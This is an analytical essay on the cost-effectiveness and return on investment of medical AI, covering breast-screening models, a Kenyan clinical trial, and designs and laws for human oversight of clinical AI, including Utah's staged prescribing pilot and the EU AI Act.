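A tool can help patients and still be a poor use of money, because the same sum might do more good elsewhere. Economists have published more than a hundred evaluations of medical AI, and most are favourable. But many leave out some of the buyer's costs, and their results can depend on assumptions that no trial had tested.

### What the reviews found

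*Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 117 evaluations. Most reported that AI saved money or was cost-effective, but only 28% included the cost of introducing the tool and 57% the cost of running it. In 63% of the evaluations, the tool was at level 4 or 5 on a nine-level scale of readiness, an early stage with little evidence from real use.

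*A systematic review of economic evidence of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Van Kessel, 2026) used a stricter count and reached a less favourable result, with a clear economic preference for AI in 36% of 98 evaluations. The method compares costs and health together, so a tool that improves health but costs more is not clearly preferred, because someone still has to decide whether the gain is worth the extra cost. This may explain much of the difference between the two reviews.

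The share of favourable results was 44% among the 51 evaluations that Van Kessel rated as high quality, which implies about 27% among the other 47. By this measure, weak methods do not explain the favourable results. Van Kessel still found no support for predictions that AI could save US healthcare $200–360 billion a year.

Few radiology studies quantify economic outcomes. Molwitz and colleagues screened 1,879 studies for a 2026 review and found only 21 that did, according to GE HealthCare. The economic benefit was clearest where diagnosis was complex, scans were numerous and the hospital paid a fixed price for the software. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which published the review, adds in *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption* that modelling studies often show lower costs than data from real use.

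*A Systematic Review of the Methods and Quality of Economic Evaluations* (2026) covers 17 studies of AI for finding or diagnosing cancer. The studies' main analyses suggested that AI was cost-effective, but the results became inconsistent when researchers varied the assumptions. Readers often can't redo the calculations. Von Gerich, Helenius and colleagues found that evaluations reported an average of 39.6% of the items on a standard checklist for economic studies of AI, and only 21.3% of the AI-specific items.

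### Costs beyond the licence

Besides the software licence, a hospital pays to connect the system to its records, train staff, protect the system from attack and check that it works on local patients. These costs can exceed the licence fee. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) models British breast screening and puts the licence at £2.02 per examination and the cost of infrastructure, governance and staff time for oversight at £3.89. An evaluation that counted only the licence would miss about two thirds of the total.

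Development costs are easy to leave out too, as in the $30 a month quoted for Sierra Leone's medicine-distribution software.

Older technology has a longer economic record. Insani, Zakiyah and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Interventions for Improving Medication Safety*, reviewed 13 studies of prescribing software, dispensing machines and pharmacist outreach, much of it without AI. Twelve found the technology cost-effective or worth more than it cost. The review reports that the technology paid for itself in 3 to 4.25 years, but this range comes from only two or three studies. The three-year figure is for a Chinese electronic record system that returned $1.45 for every dollar spent, an ROI of 45%.

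A payback period is the time until total benefits equal total costs. It is useful only if the hospital keeps the system that long, which is less certain for a language model that its maker may replace within a year.

None of the studies of prescribing software recorded how often staff followed the alerts, so it is hard to know how much of the fall in drug-related harm came from the alerts and how much from replacing handwritten prescriptions.

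The calculated return also depends on the unit of benefit. Dispensing systems cost between $0.33 and $62 per medication error avoided, but Insani and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 1% of medication errors cause harm. If the avoided errors were typical, the cost per harmful error avoided was about 100 times as high, between $33 and $6,200.

### A screening programme with invented prices

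Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and two radiologists read each mammogram, making 200,000 readings. If AI cuts the readings by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, it saves 88,000. All the prices in this example are invented. At €5 per reading, the saving is worth €440,000. The software costs €3 per woman, or €300,000:

ROI = (440,000 − 300,000) / 300,000 = 47%

Adding €100,000 for integration and monitoring raises the total cost to €400,000:

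ROI = (440,000 − 400,000) / 400,000 = 10%

A cost that many evaluations leave out therefore removes most of the return. The result is also sensitive to the fee:

| AI fee per woman | ROI, fee only | ROI with €100,000 of other costs |
|---|---|---|
| €2 | 120% | 47% |
| €3 | 47% | 10% |
| €4 | 10% | −12% |

With the other costs included, the programme breaks even at a fee of €3.40. However, €100,000 may be too little for integration and monitoring. At the cost per examination that Hill and Roadevin estimate, they would come to roughly €450,000, and the ROI at a €3 fee would be about −41%.

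Prices from real health systems vary even more. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, used figures from Linköping University Hospital, where a radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads about 29 examinations in that time. Each reading therefore costs about €2.70, and the AI licence costs €1.90 per examination. Hill and Roadevin put a reading at £25.11. Applied to the same 88,000 saved readings, these prices give very different returns:

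| Prices | Value of readings saved | Cost of AI | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping, licence only | €237,600 | €190,000 | 25% |
| UK model, licence and other costs | £2.21 million | £591,000 | 274% |

The British price of £25.11 per reading looks high. At 29 readings an hour, it would come to about £730 an hour, yet the average radiologist's salary in the same model is about £114,000 a year. Hill and Roadevin adjusted their figure for locums, workload and disagreements between readers, but these adjustments seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. According to Lyth and colleagues, an earlier British study implies a price close to the €4.80 that an outside company charges in Sweden. At €4.80 per reading and the British cost of AI, the ROI would be about −38%.

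### Whether saved time becomes saved money

At the Swedish pace, 88,000 readings take about 3,000 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. A programme that pays an outside company per reading saves the fees for those readings at once. One that employs its own radiologists saves money only if it cuts overtime, leaves a post unfilled or gives the radiologists work it would otherwise have paid someone else to do.

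Suppose 60% of the saved time in the invented example becomes saved money. The benefit is then €264,000 against costs of €400,000, and the ROI is −34%. The programme would break even if 91% of the saved time became saved money.

The remaining hours can still be valuable. Britain has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, according to figures that Hill and Roadevin cite, so a radiologist with a free afternoon could shorten another patient's wait for a diagnosis. That benefits the patient but does not help the hospital pay for the software.

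Return calculators can count time savings as income. The Radiology Business article *Radiology artificial intelligence ROI calculator demonstrates 'substantial' benefits at 5-year mark* reports an estimated five-year return of 451% for a US hospital, or 791% with radiologists' time savings included. The researchers based the calculator on expert interviews and published studies, so its figures are projections. A hospital should not expect the higher return if its salary bill does not change.

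### Cost per quality-adjusted life year

The breast-screening models below report cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is the added cost divided by the QALYs gained. Whoever pays for care compares this figure with the most they are willing to spend on a QALY. The models use limits of £20,000 in Britain, $100,000 in the United States and about S$50,000 in Singapore. Some tools are well within such limits: *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) cites a cost of £4,847 to £5,544 per QALY for an algorithm that chooses whom to screen for an irregular heartbeat.

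No limit is needed when a tool saves money and improves health. When it saves money but worsens health, the ratio is the amount saved per QALY lost, and a high figure is then good news. To avoid confusion, economists often calculate net benefit instead:

net benefit = limit × QALYs gained − added cost

Suppose a tool saves £100 per patient and loses 0.001 QALYs. At £20,000 per QALY, the lost health is worth £20, so the net benefit is £80 per patient. Deciding whether a health service should accept that trade involves ethics as well as economics.

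The table compares four models of breast screening: the Swedish and British ones, a US model (*Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, 2026) and a Singaporean model by Goh, Lim and colleagues (*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, 2026). The figures are lifetime changes per 1,000 women compared with screening without AI.

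| Model | Role of AI | QALYs gained | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Decides whether one or two radiologists read | 10.8 | −€59,320 |
| Britain | Replaces one of two readers | 0.19 | −£31,070 |
| Britain | Replaces both readers | 0.09 | −£159,550 |
| Britain | Added to two readers | 0.23 | +£72,790 |
| United States | Added to standard screening | 3.09 | +$936,430 |
| Singapore | Replaces one of two readers | 1.6 | −S$31,600 |
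| Singapore | Replaces both readers | About 7 | +S$135,000 |

In these models, AI saves money mainly when it replaces a paid reader. When it is added without replacing a reader, it costs £317,423 per quality-adjusted life year gained in Britain and $303,279 in the United States, far above the limits for cost-effectiveness.

Replacing people does not always save money, though. In the Singapore model, AI alone cuts the price of a scan from S$110 to S$80 but raises the number of false alarms among 10,000 women from 1,761 to 4,097. The follow-up tests cost more than the programme saves on radiologists. AI alone is still within the limit, at about S$18,700 per QALY, but many more healthy women would have to go through those tests.

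The health gains are the least reliable part of the table. Sweden's gain is nearly 60 times as large as Britain's for a broadly similar use of AI. Some of the gap arises because Sweden screens women from the age of 40 and more often than Britain, and because Lyth and colleagues assumed that every woman attends. But much of the Swedish gain comes from another assumption.

Lyth and colleagues took the higher detection rate from MASAI's first results and assumed that every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared between screenings. This assumption roughly halves the number of these interval cancers in their model. MASAI's final results, published after the model, showed a reduction of 12%, with a confidence interval that extended to a reduction of 35% at most. The model therefore assumes a larger benefit than the trial's data support.

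The Swedish saving comes entirely from cheaper cancer treatment. Over the women's lifetimes, the AI licence costs €20,840, about as much as the €20,703 saved on readings. If AI did not lead to earlier treatment, there would be essentially no saving and no gain in health.

Lyth and colleagues report that AI both saved money and improved health in 95.2% of their simulations. That figure reflects uncertainty about inputs such as detection rates. Every simulation used the same assumption about interval cancers, so the 95.2% can't be read as the chance that AI would have these benefits in practice.

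### Who pays and who gains

In the Swedish model, the cost of screening rises by €552 per 1,000 women and the cost of cancer treatment falls by €59,872. A screening department that looked only at its own budget would see no return, even if all the model's assumptions were right. Sweden's public health system pays for both screening and treatment, so it could move money between them. Where a clinic would have to pay for the software and an insurer would pay for treatment ten years later, the clinic has little financial reason to buy it.

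One party's return can also be another's expense. RSNA lists systems that track patients who need follow-up among the clearest economic benefits in radiology. These systems generate extra scans, which are income for the hospital and a cost for the insurer. Society gains only if the scans find enough disease that matters.

Accounts can leave out burdens that fall on patients. In the US model, AI finds 21% more noninvasive cancers, many of which would never have harmed the woman. Her insurer's payment for treatment does not reflect what she goes through in surgery or how much she worries. Insani and colleagues likewise found that studies of medication safety tended to omit lost working time and the time relatives spend on care.

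### Eight dollars per treatment failure

The Kenyan trial that followed patients of Penda Health allows a calculation with measured data. Agweyu and colleagues report that the language model cost $0.04 per patient, and their adjusted estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients:

(1,000 × $0.04) / 5 = $8 per failure averted

The model fees are $40 per 1,000 patients. At the favourable end of the interval, the clinics have 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, so each failure averted costs about $3 in fees. At the other end, they have one more failure per 1,000 patients for the same fees.

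The model fees are four cents per patient. If averting a failure is worth $20, the tool has to prevent only two failures per 1,000 patients to cover them. On this argument, a clinic need not wait for a statistically significant result before paying the fees. The main problem with the argument is that the fees are only part of the cost.

Clinicians' time could easily cost more. In the earlier Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.43 minutes with the tool and 13.01 without it, according to the news site iAfrica. The difference comes to 57 hours per 1,000 patients. At a hypothetical wage of $3 an hour, those hours would cost $171 and raise the cost per averted failure from $8 to $42. In the later trial, however, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may have been small.

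Coaching, monitoring and software maintenance are also missing. Their cost per visit falls as the number of visits rises. If they cost $20,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, they would add $0.05 per visit in a network with 400,000 annual visits and $2 in a single clinic with 10,000. At $2 per visit, the cost per averted failure would be more than $400. Molwitz likewise says in the RSNA article that radiology software that is economical in a national screening programme may not be in a small private practice.

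The tool may also have saved some money. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient (interval $0.04 to $0.25), which is more than the model fee. This result needs confirmation because Agweyu and colleagues made the comparison after the trial, and spending on almost all other medicines was similar. The saving goes to whoever pays for the medicines, and a clinic that sells them would lose income.

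Eight dollars per failure can't be compared directly with a limit per QALY, because the trial did not measure how much health a patient loses from a failure. If the loss is equivalent to two days of full health, which is only a guess, the fees come to about $1,500 per QALY. Preventing a failure that ends in a long hospital stay would be worth far more than preventing one that means another week of coughing.

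### The price of a reviewer

The Swedish and British models can also estimate the value of a human reader. In one version of the Swedish model, AI clears the low-risk examinations alone and one radiologist reads the rest. Compared with the main version, this saves about €29,900 in screening costs and loses 5.6 QALYs per 1,000 women. Excluding treatment costs, keeping the human readings therefore costs about €5,300 per QALY, which most European health services would consider good value.

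In the British model, keeping one human reader alongside AI costs £128 more per woman than AI alone and gains 0.0001 QALYs, or about £1.3 million per QALY. The health difference is uncertain, but even with the estimate least favourable to AI alone, keeping the reader would cost about £134,000 per QALY, well above the British limit.

The two models disagree so widely because they use different prices for a reading and different estimates of the health that a reader protects. The Swedish figure depends on the same generous assumption about interval cancers, and the British figure depends on a high price for readings. Hill and Roadevin did not model changes in the software's accuracy, so the British figure leaves out any value a reader has in noticing that an update has made the software worse.

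The cost of reviewing alerts depends mainly on how many are false. With Epic's newer sepsis model, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis, unless the hospital silenced repeats. At five minutes per alert and an illustrative wage of $60 an hour, that is $105 to $175 for each patient who develops sepsis. If one in 50 of those patients survived because of the alert, the reviewers' time would cost at most $8,750 per life saved. This would be excellent value if the ward had nurses to spare. If it did not, the real loss would be the care that other patients missed during those two or three hours.

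### The claim that 95% of pilots brought no return

In 2025 many news reports said that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots had brought no return. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's NANDA project. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

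The 95% figure includes organisations that never ran a pilot, so it is a poor description of what happened to pilots. In the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated a tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. About one in four of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. General chatbots did better. Roughly 80% of organisations had explored or piloted them, and 40% had deployed them.

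The researchers counted a tool as successful if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, rather than calculating returns from company accounts. Such an effect may take longer to appear than a pilot lasts, and a company that never measured its savings would have none to report. The researchers described their figures as only directionally accurate. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents that can learn and remember, the kind of system the report recommends.

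The report shows that many organisations had tried generative AI without seeing a clear financial benefit. It is weak evidence about decision support in safety-critical work, because few of the projects involved it and because profit is the wrong test for a tool meant to prevent injuries. A hospital could lose money on a sepsis alert and still consider it worth having.

According to GE HealthCare, the consultancy Deloitte asked 180 health executives about AI, and 3% reported significant returns. Because 51% had not measured the return at all, the 97% who did not report significant returns cannot all be counted as failures.

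## Studies that compare forms of oversight

How much a reviewer helps depends partly on how an organisation arranges the work. Most studies compare people who have a tool with people who do not, so a poor result may come from a weak tool or a bad arrangement. A few studies keep the tool much the same and change what the person sees, learns or decides. Nearly all of these took place in laboratories or reused old cases.

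### Who judges first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, which first appeared in June 2025, compared using AI before and after answering in a trial of 70 US physicians. They had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The 27 physicians in one group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and revised or kept them. The system could also compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise each diagnosis.

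| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with reference sources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the group that used AI second (interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it can't show that order is unimportant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

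The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who then consulted the AI, so their gain of 6.8 points may partly reflect a second look at the case. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Even so, both gains are larger than the two-point gain in Goh and colleagues' earlier trial, which used the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit the new instructions and workflow, because unaided physicians scored about the same in both trials, as did the AI alone. But participants in the later trial were also more familiar with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

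In this trial, asking the physician to answer first did not produce the two independent opinions it is meant to, because the AI received the physician's answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. Software could avoid the problem by saving the AI's analysis before showing the AI the physician's answers, but the trial did not test that.

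The AI-first order also benefited from a strong AI and no planted errors. Suppose that seeing the advice first raises acceptance of good advice from 60% to 80% and of bad advice from 30% to 50%. If 90% of the advice is good, the AI-first order is better unless accepting bad advice does more than nine times as much harm as accepting good advice does good. If only 60% is good, that threshold falls to 1.5 times.

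### Prompts to think before accepting advice

Making people answer first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", features that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared three of them in an online experiment with 199 people, whose task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. Others saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and others worked without AI.

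The forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with explanations alone. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an organisation that chose a design based on users' preferences might pick one that does less to reduce overreliance.

People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy mental effort, also benefited more. Such prompts may therefore be least helpful to the staff most likely to accept advice without checking it.

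If such prompts also make people reject more good advice, the experiment is consistent with the physicians' results, in which going first had no clear advantage. Choosing ingredients is far from safety-critical work, and one session can't show whether a prompt still makes people think after they have seen it hundreds of times.

### Whether people need feedback

Berger and colleagues argue that a lack of feedback helps explain the poor results of human-AI pairs in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. In a reanalysis released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, they sorted the meta-analysis's 370 comparisons by whether participants received feedback, which nearly always meant seeing the correct answer after each case. The figures below compare the pair with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

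| Condition | Comparisons | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Among the studies that explained the AI's suggestions, feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Among those that didn't, feedback made no detectable difference. This makes sense if explanations give people something to check and people can learn from feedback whether their checking worked.

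The data make this idea worth testing but do not establish it. None of the 74 studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. The 98 comparisons with feedback come from only ten studies, and at least 36 of the comparisons come from one study that used product reviews and law-school admission questions. Only four studies combined explanations with feedback. If those four happened to choose tasks on which people and AI make different mistakes, their human-AI pairs would have done well anyway.

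Berger and colleagues checked for such differences by adding the factors from the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the result never changed. This check can't correct for unrecorded differences. Both intervals for feedback also include zero, so the reanalysis does not show that pairs with feedback outperform their better member working alone.

The studies may understate learning because most report one average for the whole session, including the early cases, before people had learned anything. Berger and colleagues found case-by-case data for three studies, in which participants came to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when the task offered useful signals of who was right.

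People in safety-critical work seldom learn the outcome of every case. A radiologist may hear within weeks that a woman recalled for more tests is healthy, but learn about a missed cancer only years later, if at all. Because radiologists find out about false alarms more readily than misses, they could learn to dismiss too many warnings. Hospitals could instead let staff practise on old cases with known outcomes. Supervisors can also give feedback, as they did in the trial of driver coaching.

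### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Routing by confidence changes the person's role more because the software settles some cases alone. Leibig and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a version called decision referral on past German mammograms. The software decided the examinations it was confident about, whether normal or suspicious, and referred the rest to a radiologist. For those, the researchers used a radiologist's original verdict.

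One test used 2,793 examinations with cancer and 80,058 without. The software alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, and was less accurate than the average radiologist. With decision referral, the software settled 63% of the examinations and left the rest to the radiologist. Sensitivity was then 2.6 percentage points higher, and specificity 1.0 point higher, than for the radiologist alone. Software that is less accurate than a radiologist can therefore improve the result if it can flag which of its answers are reliable.

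*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, which also takes account of how reliable the clinician is. CoDoC uses the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis from each past case to learn the ranges of scores in which the clinician is more likely to be right, and it defers to the clinician in those ranges. It does not need the images or any change to the AI.

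On past data from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two radiologists with a third to settle disagreements, and missed no more cancers. It also cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI products but did not help with the other two.

Both studies assume that radiologists would read the referred cases as they had read them before. But more of the referred cases are difficult, and reading only these all day could make radiologists more alert or more tired. The software's confidence scores may also become misleading when a clinic buys a new scanner. Even MASAI, which tested routing on real patients, did not let software clear women without a radiologist. Some of Leibig's team worked for Vara, which sells mammography AI.

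### Choosing a design from measured behaviour

CoDoC uses opinions that clinicians gave before they had the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) instead measure how people behave when they see an AI's prediction. Two of the three researchers also ran the experiment with radiologists and chest X-rays.

Their method records how often people are right at each level of AI confidence. If people distrust the AI or stop trying when it seems sure, that is already reflected in the result, so a designer can choose who should decide without knowing why people behave as they do. An invented example with 1,000 cases shows the procedure:

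| AI confidence | Cases | AI alone right | Person alone right | Person who sees the prediction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| 75% | 300 | 75% | 74% | 76% |
| 55% | 300 | 55% | 69% | 70% |

The AI alone gets 770 cases right, and people who see its prediction for every case get 798. The total rises to 818 when the AI decides the 400 cases it is most confident about and people decide the rest with its predictions. If those people don't see the predictions, the total is still 809, so most of the improvement comes from dividing the work.

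The researchers found the same pattern in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own judgement than because they underrated the AI. They also tried less hard when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Automation was valuable, but showing people the prediction added almost nothing.

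This result supports the radiologist experiment's conclusion that dividing cases between people and AI can achieve more than having AI advise on all of them, but it does not show how a hospital should divide them. A missed cancer does far more harm than a false alarm, so a hospital would have to measure the two kinds of error separately. It would also have to repeat the measurements after automating the easy cases, because people may work differently when only hard ones remain. A company could use the same procedure to decide where to allow overrides, such as on new products but not on mature ones.

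### Utah's staged release of control

Another approach is to begin with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from preapproved treatments. It can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

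For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. Published accounts differ. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, quotes the company as promising two independent physicians in the first stage and a monthly 10% sample in the third, plus a review of every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about 500 further patients.

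Lund reports that the company must spend at least four weeks in the first stage and at least eight in the second before moving to the next stage. The AI must also reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the company needs the state's written approval.

A physician who must approve prescriptions in advance can stop a dangerous one before it reaches the patient, whereas a physician who only reviews them later can at best limit the harm and prevent the same mistake from happening again.

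The consumer group Public Citizen objects to the general approach, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions, also moves from advance approval to later review. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about that pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

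### What the reviews in Utah could detect

Suppose the acne AI makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 prescriptions, each patient receives one prescription, and physicians recognise every error they see. If they review n prescriptions, the chance that they see at least one serious error is:

chance = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Prescriptions reviewed | Chance of seeing a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible if they see none |
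|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1 in 34 |
| 500 | 39% | 1 in 167 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 334 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If the serious error rate were 1 in 1,000, the pilot would still have a 61% chance of completing its first two stages without a serious error, so a clean record at that point would be weak evidence of safety. If physicians recognised only 70% of serious errors, the chance of finding at least one among 500 prescriptions would fall from 39% to 30%.

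The chance of finding a serious error in the third stage depends on how many patients sign up. Suppose the AI issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 10% of them. About two patients a month would receive a seriously wrong prescription, but the 200 checks would have only an 18% chance of including one. The first two stages take at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months for the third. In that time, physicians would check 1,800 prescriptions and have an 83% chance of finding at least one serious error. By then, about 18 patients would have received a seriously wrong prescription, and most of those prescriptions would not have been checked.

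Checking a sample weekly instead of monthly finds errors sooner, but does not change these chances if the total number of checks is the same. Reviewing every reported side effect could help much more, because it directs physicians to the patients most likely to have come to harm. It would not catch a mistake that the patient doesn't notice, such as treating a more dangerous skin condition as acne.

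Agreement is also a poor measure of rare errors. The 95% target allows 50 disagreements in 1,000 prescriptions, even if some of those 50 prescriptions are dangerous. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases, but this doesn't show whether any of the others were dangerous. Physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may also agree too readily. The company could test this by having some physicians choose a treatment without seeing the AI's choice.

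The pilot could still be reasonable, because creams for mild acne are relatively safe and serious errors may be much rarer than 1 in 1,000. KSL reports that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. But the same schedule would provide far too little evidence for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

The company remains responsible throughout. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids it to use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm from the AI's output. Utah can relax its own laws but not federal ones, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the AI is a medical device that needs FDA review.

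### The duty to oversee in European law

The European Union legally requires human oversight of AI it classes as high-risk. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

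Under the original Act, these rules applied to listed uses, such as prioritising emergency calls, from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so organisations need to check the current text for the dates in force.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded from research on human judgement that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the people overseeing it. He proposes that agencies justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed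 oversight works, and submit both to public review.

People sometimes oversee a tool well, as the call screeners in Allegheny County and the pharmacists in Shanghai did, but both groups could check the tool against other information. Their success therefore does not justify assuming that any trained person can oversee any tool. Green wants an agency to produce this kind of evidence for its own arrangement.

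Defenders of Article 14 can also point out that it requires more than a signature, because the overseer must understand the tool and know about automation bias. However, the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that training alone is a weak safeguard.

An overseer who misses individual errors can still be useful. A radiologist may notice that recalls for further tests have risen sharply since a software update, and a patient who wants to challenge a decision needs someone with the power to change it. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they do not justify relying on that person to catch each mistake.

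Regulators could ask organisations to test the reviewer as well as the software. If an organisation added 100 known errors to a reviewer's ordinary work and the reviewer caught 90, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 83% and 94%. The organisation would have to intercept the planted errors before they reached anyone, and include enough cases with correct advice to measure how often the reviewer rejected it.
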